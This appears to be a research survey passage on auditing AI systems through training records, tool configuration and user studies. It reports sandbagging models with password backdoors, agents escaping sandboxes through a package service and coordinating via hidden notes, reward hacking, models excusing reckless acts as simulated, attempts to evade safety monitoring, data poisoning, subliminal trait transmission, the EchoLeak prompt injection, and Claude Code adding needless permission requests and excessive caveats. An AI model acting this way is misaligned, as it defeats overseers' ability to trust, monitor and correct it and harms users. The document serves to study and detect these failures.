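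A later game led by the UK AI Security Institute added decoys, and the investigators did much worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid their true ability on certain tests, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three sound models of sandbagging.

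The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and reached two out of five. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

The blue team never knew how the red team had trained the models. That record would probably have quickly shown which ones were sandbagging. The red team made the sandbaggers that were hardest to detect by training them to imitate a weaker model, and a training set full of a weaker model's answers, with better ones wherever the password appears, has few innocent explanations. Training records would help less with a model that came to sandbag by accident, since nobody would have written a training set for that purpose. Taylor and colleagues also warn that ten models (counting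 an easier trial game) and a single blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

AuditBench is a larger test that uses software agents in place of human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They then used one of two forms of further training to teach each model not to confess, which made 56 models in all. An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

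The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many raw-text openings for the target to continue outside the chat format. Another tool, which had the target write the user's side of the conversation, reached 53.2%. Tools that read or altered the target's activations helped with some models but did worse overall than these two.

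None of the 13 set-ups included the training data, but the most successful tools appear to work partly by recovering traces of it. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting with the target. When the target had to write user messages, however, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An investigator with access to the training conversations could have seen those users there directly.

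The agent's success also depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. An auditor who questions a model and finds nothing would want to know which group it resembles, and the training records show this.

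These results probably overstate how easily an auditor could find a flaw by reading a commercial model's data. Half of each conversation set displayed the planted behaviour, whereas a real corpus is much larger and its flaws may appear in only a small share of it. Sheshadri and colleagues also say that a behaviour planted in a model through narrow training may be easier to detect than one that emerged gradually.

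### How to trace a behaviour to its source

The simplest method is a corpus search. The investigator searches an index of the training text for something specific, such as a test question or an odd claim that the model keeps repeating. Exact matching finds copies, while comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together) can find paraphrases. A match shows that the model could have learned something from the text, but doesn't prove that it did. Even so, if a benchmark's answers are in the corpus, a high score on that benchmark can't be taken at face value.

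In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of the text it learns from, so investigators search the stored episodes for the behaviour they are studying. They usually classify episodes using a language model with a rubric, much like the judges that grade transcripts. They sample episodes from each family of tasks, count those that contain the behaviour, weight the counts by the size of each family, and repeat this for early, middle and late stages of training.

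The resulting rate does not show whether training encouraged the behaviour. To find out, investigators have to compare the rewards of episodes with and without it on the same task. Suppose a model attempts a task 1,000 times. It exploits a flaw in the scoring in 50 attempts, 45 of which earn the reward, and works honestly in the other 950, 95 of which earn the reward. Further training will make the exploit more common, because it succeeds 90% of the time while honest work succeeds 10% of the time. If the task is one of thousands, the overall rate of exploits could still look negligible.

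Data attribution estimates how much a given training example contributed to a behaviour. The classic tool is the influence function. Let θ stand for the model's weights, *L*(*z*, θ) for its error on training example *z*, and *f*(θ) for a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. If the model trained on *n* examples, removing *z* would change *f* by approximately

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

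The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, and it describes how strongly the data as a whole constrain the weights in each direction. The estimate is large when the example pushed the weights in a direction that affects the behaviour and that the other data constrain only weakly.

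For example, suppose a model's only weight is the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4, and the error on each number is half its squared distance from the weight. Then *H* is 1, and the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the average by (4 − 10)/4, or −1.5. But the true change is −2, because the other three numbers average 2.

The formula approximates the effect of small changes, and it becomes less accurate as the investigator removes more data. *H* also has to be approximated, because a language model has billions of weights. The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum error, but training normally stops earlier. In reinforcement learning, removing an environment would also have changed the model's behavior in later episodes, and therefore the training data they produced. The formula doesn't account for this. Attribution is therefore better for choosing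 which examples to inspect than for determining what caused a failure.

The strongest evidence comes from ablation, in which researchers retrain the model without the suspect data and compare it with the original. To save computing time, they can fork the training by starting two runs from the same saved checkpoint, one with the suspect data and one without. Even runs on identical data differ somewhat by chance, so a comparison needs several runs of each kind or an effect much larger than the usual variation.

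### Rewarded exploits at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed millions of stored runs from training and testing. The earliest precursor it describes dates from May 8, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet with material from Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get online through the internal service that supplied software packages. It failed but left a file there. On May 12 another agent, which lacked a protein database, used the service to leave a note asking other agents to upload the database. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. By May 26 agents had used information from these notes to reach the internet.

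The model behind most of the July attack had been in training while the board and the internet connection were available. It did not invent the tactic during the July test. In July the agents found a new way to leave messages, in folder names, but they used the same service as the agents in May.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar exploits. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and observing the results. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, submitted that copy as its own work and earned the reward. Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a specified last-updated time, which the site offered no way to set. The agent discovered that its browser had far more control over the computer than it should have, used that control to change the time and earned the reward.

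According to OpenAI, cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the attack, mostly in the form of looking up answers on public websites or in version histories. Out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure rose over the part of one run for which OpenAI charts it. In that model's training, unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate, but its more serious forms, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. Anyone who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training with a collaboration tool, in which agents did better by working together.

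The circumstantial case is strong because the conduct in training closely resembles the conduct in July, much of it involved the same service, and the rewards provide a mechanism. But OpenAI already knew the model had gone wrong when it searched the model's training, and such a search is likely to turn up something that looks like a cause. To test the explanation, investigators would also need the same counts for models that never did anything similar.

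### Biased reasoning at Anthropic

Anthropic made such a comparison when it looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its Mythos 5 incident, and the result was much less clear. It ran a classifier over training episodes from five models to flag cases in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. The classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late.

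Most of these cases were mild. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for what it was about to do. In 18.6%, it invented a reason to give up. Only 0.5% involved the claim that the situation was not real, which was Mythos 5's main justification in the incident.

Anthropic therefore ran a separate search for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused because its surroundings were simulated. It found them in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks. When faults in some of those tasks made the intended solution unavailable, the model guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other people's accounts or invented data. In one episode it had no credit card of its own, so it bought a ticket with a colleague's card and reasoned that this was fine in a sandbox. The websites in these tasks were simulated,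 but Anthropic suggests that long training in simulations may make a model more likely to assume it is in one when it is unsure.

Anthropic also tested finished models in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, with five runs of each. A model judge scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. The scores corresponded poorly with the rates late in training.

| Model | Late training: episodes flagged for biased reasoning | Late training: risky acts excused as simulated, in certain computer-use tasks | Finished model: average test score |
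|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.1% | 0.081% | about 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 0.14% | about 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.21% | about 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 0.022% | about 1.6 |

Mythos 5 has the lowest rate in the first column of figures and the worst test score. Opus 5 has the highest rate in both training columns and one of the best scores. The rates are hard to compare because the environments differed between models, and Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild cases in training relate to the severe one in the incident. An investigator who looked only at Mythos 5 could have presented the password guessing and the borrowed credit card as the origin of its later behaviour, but the figures for Opus 5 make that explanation less plausible.

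Because the rates did not rise during training, Anthropic concludes that its environments do not obviously encourage biased reasoning. But a steady or falling average can hide a few tasks in which the behaviour was rewarded, so comparing rewards within each task would be more informative. The classifier also depends on the model writing down its justification, so the rates would fall in the same way if the model kept the behaviour but stopped explaining it.

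Anthropic's most useful finding came from an experiment with alignment environments it had developed, in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model earns the reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic started with a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, whose average test score was about 5.2. The training that produced the released model lowered the score to about 4.1, while a fork with more alignment environments lowered it to about 2.8. This is good evidence that training in these environments reduces biased reasoning, although it appears to rest on one run of each kind. The experiment does not explain why the checkpoint scored 5.2.

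The investigation also found that Anthropic had originally trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chosen between them. One included early alignment environments. The other omitted them and penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now calls removing the environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Even a complete set of transcripts of Mythos 5 in use would not show that the other version existed.

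### Training a model on bad environments

Researchers can also test a suspected cause by adding it to training instead of removing it. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that its models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* calls the resulting model Hacker-Opus. In simulated tests, it attacked computer systems without authorisation, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested did so in any run.

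The same model misbehaved less before the extra training, so the environments very probably caused the increase. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage or a drive for reward beyond the current episode. The experiment shows that rewarding a large amount of cheating can produce a model willing to attack outsiders, but it doesn't establish whether the much smaller share of flawed environments in ordinary training caused the real incidents. Anthropic says only that the flaws may have contributed.

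Researchers without access to a company's production environments can test part of this. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI, follows up an Anthropic study which found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in production environments also misbehaved elsewhere. The three researchers used non-production environments and published their code and some of the checkpoints and episodes. Such work can establish whether a mechanism is plausible, but not what happened in the training of a particular commercial model.

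### Traits that a reader of the data would miss

Even complete access to the training data would not always reveal what a model learned from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then trained a second copy of the same underlying model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. A person reading the numbers would find no reference to owls, and language models that Cloud and colleagues used as classifiers could not reliably detect the trait either.

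The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families, so an auditor can check which models wrote the training data. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and a record of which model wrote which data could reveal a route for hidden traits that the auditor would miss by reading the data. The record would show only that transmission was possible, so the auditor would still have to test the trained model for the trait.

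Data poisoning is hard to find for a different reason: the harmful material can be a tiny part of the training data. Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the number may be different for subtler behaviour or much larger models.

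Suppose 250 of the 100 million documents in a corpus are poisoned. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing a poisoned one. If the auditor knows the trigger phrase, an exact search of the whole corpus will find every document that contains it. Corpus search is therefore far better at explaining a known trigger than at certifying that there are none.

Cen and Alur (2024), who examined what access AI auditors need, observe that the same training data can yield different models. The order of the data, the random starting values, the learning method and the reward all affect the result. In AuditBench, models with the same planted behaviour differed greatly in how readily they revealed it, because their other training differed. An auditor can rule out some explanations by inspecting the data, but still has to test the resulting model.

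### What only the training records show

In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was adding excessive caveats and disclaimers to its answers, exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments. In a transcript from ordinary use, a long list of caveats would look like caution. Only someone with the training records could see that the model had learned to add them because they increased its reward.

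Training records also help an auditor judge how far to rely on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. It tries hard to avoid this, because such training might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. An auditor who plans to use a model's reasoning as evidence should first check the training records to see whether the model came from one of the affected runs, since the transcript doesn't show this.

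Training records can also show what warnings a developer had and how it responded. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. An auditor could re-examine a sample of dismissed warnings, which would cost little compared with retraining a model.

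Stronger evidence takes far more resources to obtain. To look up a test question or the history of one environment, an auditor needs an index and somebody who knows the system. Classifying millions of episodes takes substantial computing power, and people have to validate the classifier. A fork requires the developer to have kept the checkpoint, environments and software in working order, and to divert computing capacity from its next model. Retraining a large model from scratch to test one hypothesis will usually be too expensive. It makes sense to start with the records that are easier to examine and to ask for a fork only once they point to a specific suspected cause.

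METR wants companies to do this work routinely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies systematically log incidents of misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones to find the motives involved and how training and deployment gave rise to them. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them. An outside reviewer could usefully check what the company compared the failed model with, since a company that examines only that model can easily mistake whatever it did during training for a cause.

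## How are tools and configuration examined, and what does that uncover?

After a developer rules out training as the cause of a failure, the system prompt, the scaffold, the tools or the servers could still have caused it. All of them affect what users get, and an engineer can change any of them in minutes without touching the model's weights. Such a change may not show up in a transcript.

### Faults between components

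Teams usually test a component on its own, with a stand-in that returns what the testers believe the connected component would return. If that belief is out of date, both components can pass their tests and still fail together. Suppose a calendar tool switches from local time to Greenwich time, and its documentation says so. Customers miss their appointments even though the tool works as documented and the agent passes its own tests, which still use local time.

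*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites as a warning the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. According to incident analyses, the causes were a control software update that went into service without adequate review and pilots' lack of training in countering the resulting errors. Aircraft certification therefore requires evidence from the same level as the fault, which means testing the whole system when the fault involves the whole system.

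Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024 to see whether AI auditing does anything similar. Of 4,259 documents, 58 treated the integration of components as central. That fraction exaggerates the neglect, because the total includes 1,443 duplicates and the search terms also match papers that use AI to audit something else. Of the 58, 65.5% propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one, leaving only 20 that apply one. Technical performance is the quality assessed most often (69.0%), while only six documents assess compatibility, meaning whether the connected parts work together properly. Some are presented as system audits but measure only the model. Davis and colleagues also cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues, in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% the full system.

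The review sorts integration into three sites, with hospital examples for each:

| Site of integration | What meets there | Example of an audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-component | Parts of one AI system, such as data and model | Do patient records pick up formatting errors on their way to a diagnostic model? |
| System-environment | One AI system and its surroundings | How do physicians use the system's recommendations when they decide whom to treat first? |
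| Multi-system | Two or more AI systems | What happens when a language model's summaries feed a separate model that predicts risk? |

Davis and colleagues found the least published work on multi-system sites. Auditors tended to assess the supplier's model and the customer's application separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other. Their search of academic databases predates most current agents. Those databases also under-represent industry work, and companies may run integration checks that they never publish.

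### Which information points to which cause?

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They divide the information investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information, and match each item to the causes it can help identify.

| Kind of information | Items | Causes it can help to identify |
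|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt; logs of the scaffold's components | System factors |
| Activity logs | User prompts; outside material such as web pages | Contextual factors |
| Activity logs | Written reasoning; responses and actions; timestamps and identifiers | All three |
| System documentation and access | Documentation; change logs; artefacts such as scaffold code | System factors |
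| System documentation and access | Exact settings; permission to run the model and system | All three, mainly by reconstructing the incident |
| Tool information | Version; available actions; access requirements; stored data; state; errors | Contextual factors |

Activity logs omit some information about tools. The log of an agent that operates a web browser may consist of screenshots, which won't show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, and a record of how the agent gained access.

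The scheme has been applied to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public advisories establish that the scaffold failed to filter the email and that the model complied, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. An investigator would need activity logs and the model's written reasoning to answer that. They would also need the change logs for Copilot's defences to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

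### How to examine tools and settings

An auditor can start by listing the tools, models and software libraries the system uses, with their versions. The auditor should compile this inventory from the running system and compare it with the documentation, which may be out of date. Chan and colleagues point out that tests before release can't account for tools that users or deployers connect later, and that two instances of the same system may have different tools. Each deployment therefore needs its own inventory.

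Hidden components make tools and configuration harder to examine. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users of the coding agent Claude Code complained that it handed tasks to a smaller model, Haiku, more often than they expected, and that only verbose logs showed this. A tool that runs on another company's servers can also change while its version number stays the same. An auditor can detect such changes by sending the tool the same harmless request at intervals and comparing the replies.

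The records needed for an inventory are often kept in different places. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical data platform whose auditors ask which software libraries an analyst used in a given study and whether the system had checked patients' consent. The answers come from separate components that keep records in different formats, so someone has to join the records before anyone can query them. *AuditMAI* is a blueprint with a partial prototype, and the paper doesn't measure how many faults it would catch.

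Using the inventory, the auditor can compare the permissions each tool grants with those the task needs. An agent that answers questions about orders needs to read the order database. If its credentials also let it delete orders, Ezell and colleagues would count this as excessive access, which an attacker could exploit. The permissions an agent has used so far don't reliably show what it needs, since a rare but legitimate task may not have come up yet. It is safer to work out the required permissions from the task description, remove the rest in a test copy and see whether anything breaks.

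The current settings show only how the system is configured now, so the auditor also needs a history of each change, including when it was made, who made it and who approved it. Plotting the rate of a problem against these dates can quickly narrow down the possible causes, unless several changes took effect at about the same time. Outsiders can sometimes do part of this work. For example, Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the changes in each version of Claude Code by date. But such a list covers releases of the program, and a company can change how its servers behave without releasing anything.

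Auditors should test stated boundaries. If a prompt states that the agent has no internet access, as the prompts in Anthropic's hacking exercises wrongly did, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the run, using an ordinary program with the same permissions as the agent. One failed attempt to load a web page doesn't show that the sandbox is closed, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that supplied software packages. The tester should try every service the sandbox can reach, while a colleague uses a machine the agent cannot control to monitor outgoing traffic. They must repeat the test after each change to the network.

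If these checks point to a possible cause, the investigator can test it with a replay, which runs the same task again with one component changed, such as last month's version of a tool, and everything else fixed. Because models answer differently from run to run, both versions need many runs. Changing one setting at a time can miss faults that appear only when two settings coincide. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, and changing them one at a time tests only 11. Six well-chosen configurations can include every pair of values at least once, though they could still miss a fault that needs three conditions.

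Reconciliation compares what a tool reported with the state of the outside system. The auditor matches each tool call to an outside record, usually by an order or transaction number, and looks for calls without a record, records without a call, and pairs whose contents differ. Comparing only totals can miss errors, because an overpayment on one order can cancel an underpayment on another.

### A refund that went wrong

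In an invented example, an online shop's agent handles returns. Under the shop's policy, customers who change their minds pay a 15% restocking fee, and customers who received damaged goods get a full refund. A customer returns a damaged lamp that cost $120. The agent reads the policy correctly and calls the refund tool with the order number and an amount of $120. The tool returns a message that it has accepted a refund of $120, and the agent passes this on to the customer, but the payment company's record shows a refund of $102.

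The refund tool has an optional setting that deducts the restocking fee. The setting was off by default in version 2.3, but the supplier turned it on in version 2.4. The agent never specifies the setting, so the tool now deducts $18, but the tool's reply still repeats the amount the agent requested. Each component still passes its own checks. The supplier's tests confirm that the new default deducts 15%, as documented. The shop tests its agent with a stand-in that behaves like version 2.3, and the payment company pays exactly what the tool requests.

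| Check | Result in this case |
|---|---|
| Reading the transcript | Correct decision, correct amount, confirmation received |
| Inventory of versions | The live tool is version 2.4, but the shop tested with 2.3: a lead |
| Comparison of permissions | Nothing wrong, since the agent may issue refunds |
| Test of stated boundaries | Nothing wrong, since the agent stayed within them |
| Reconciliation with payment records | The customer received $18 too little: the fault |
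| Configuration history | Shortfalls began on the day version 2.4 went live: a probable cause |
| Replay on a test account | Version 2.3 pays $120 and version 2.4 pays $102: the cause confirmed |

Reconciliation reveals the fault, and the history and replay explain it. The payment record alone would not have been enough either, because $102 is the correct refund on a $120 order when a customer changes her mind. The fault shows only when someone compares the payment with the reason for the return.

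A small sample can be enough to find a fault of this kind. If 30% of refunds are for damaged goods, ten randomly chosen refunds have about a 97% chance of including at least one. Comparing each of the ten with its payment record would then expose the shortfall, which even ten thousand transcripts would not reveal without payment records. The shop could also have the tool report the amount it paid, so that the transcripts include it and the agent might detect the error.

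### Grok's altered prompt

On May 14, 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the Grok response bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. According to IT-Online, xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented the company's review process for prompts.

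Grok publicly gave the same off-topic answer to many unrelated questions, so the users' own prompts were an unlikely cause. But the replies alone could not show whether somebody had edited the system prompt, retrained the model or altered the material that Grok retrieved before answering. A complete transcript would have included the new instruction, but not who wrote it or that it lacked approval. To establish those facts, an investigator needs the configuration history and the access records for the system that stores the prompt. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person could have had such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first.

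xAI promised stricter checks on prompt changes, a monitoring team on duty around the clock and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders follow the history of a setting that had been invisible to them. It is only useful if the published prompt is the one in use, and someone able to bypass the review might bypass publication too. An auditor can check by comparing the published text with the prompt that the live servers send to the model. There was reason to test the new controls as well: as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls, xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some of its sources.

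### Three bugs behind Claude's uneven answers

Configuration failures are harder to recognise when their effects are less strange. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that serves the models:

| Fault | Main period | What users could see |
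|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 to September 4, later on some platforms | Worse answers, often for the rest of a conversation |
| A misconfiguration gave high probability to words that should be rare | August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| New code exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | Late August to September 4 for Claude Haiku 3.5, and to September 12 for Claude Opus 3 | Inconsistent quality, with a prompt working once and failing the next time |

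The compiler bug shows how a repair in one place can uncover a fault in another. To choose each word, the software calculates the probability of every candidate and picks among the most likely. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different top candidates, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable word. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely candidates. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

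Anthropic found that this bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. An auditor who replays a failed request on different hardware, or with extra logging, may therefore get a good answer and wrongly conclude that the configuration was not at fault.

The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the Claude Code users active while the fault lasted had at least one message misrouted. An auditor should therefore count affected users as well as affected requests, especially since a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too.

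Stray Thai characters in a conversation pointed to a technical fault, but a misrouted request only produced a weaker answer, and users could not tell which servers had handled it. Other users still got normal answers, so the complaints contradicted each other. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the failures harder to find and reproduce.

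Anthropic had the configuration history, but when complaints jumped on August 29, it did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. If a log had recorded the server group for each request, Anthropic could have directly compared answer quality between groups. On September 12, Anthropic announced on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. The full explanation followed on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

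### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed within months. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses had made Claude Code appear frozen. On March 26, it introduced a bug in how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning. On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction limiting the length of Claude's messages. The model's weights had not changed and direct access through Anthropic's API was unaffected, so an auditor who tested only the model would have found nothing wrong.

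When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of the March 26 bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly lacked any record of why it had chosen its approach, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic locates the bug "at the intersection" of the program's context management, the programming interface and the reasoning feature. Human and automated code reviews, tests of single units and of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's own staff didn't catch it. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

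Afterwards Anthropic gave the faulty code to its review tool. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the code of the connected components, while Opus 4.6 did not. This fits the idea that reviewers need to see both sides of a connection, but the test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the tool raises.

The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic discovered its effect only when it removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Small declines take many runs to detect. If an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, an evaluator needs about 2,900 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks for both versions can reduce that number, but a few hundred runs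 will often be too few to detect the fall.

Anthropic says that on April 20 it removed the instruction that set word limits. InfoQ reports that a user still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt afterwards. Both accounts may be correct, because the wording he quotes, "short and concise", doesn't set a word limit. A published history of the full prompt would show whether they are.

Meanwhile, a user had done her own audit. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. InfoQ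 judges that these symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later identified, though Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims.

However, she linked the decline to a feature introduced in February that hid the model's reasoning from users, which Anthropic does not list among the causes. Anthropic does mention a change in how the program displays reasoning, but only because that change suppressed the March 26 bug in most sessions, and it isn't clear whether this is the same feature. Laurenzo could tell from her logs that something had gone wrong and roughly when, but she lacked the history of Anthropic's internal changes. Anthropic had that history but at first could not reproduce what users were reporting. Comparing her sessions with a dated list of changes would have narrowed the possible causes for both.

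## What does the setting of use reveal that tests do not?

Users noticed that Claude Code had got worse while Anthropic's tests were still passing. Tests can miss a problem like this because people use a system differently from the testers, because the model behaves differently when it takes a situation for a test, or because the harm or benefit comes after the session has ended. Kirgis and colleagues use the term "external validity" for how well a benchmark result carries over to real use. To measure it, auditors need evidence from users and about what happens to them afterwards.

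### A randomised study of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

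Participants imagined themselves as the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

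The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high, enough to turn a success rate of 33% into about 47%. The groups did not differ statistically significantly in choosing a course of action. But with 600 answers per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about eight percentage points or more, so the models may have slightly helped or harmed people's decisions.

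### What the conversations explained

The transcripts show two points at which help was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop occurred partly because participants left out facts the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 opened with only partial information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

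Participants then failed to use much of what the models offered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The control group, who used ordinary methods instead of a model, did at least as well as the participants who used one. An auditor with only the transcripts could not have known this, because the transcripts don't include the participants' final answers or what the same people would have done without a model. The auditor would have seen the models mention a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, and might have concluded that they were helping.

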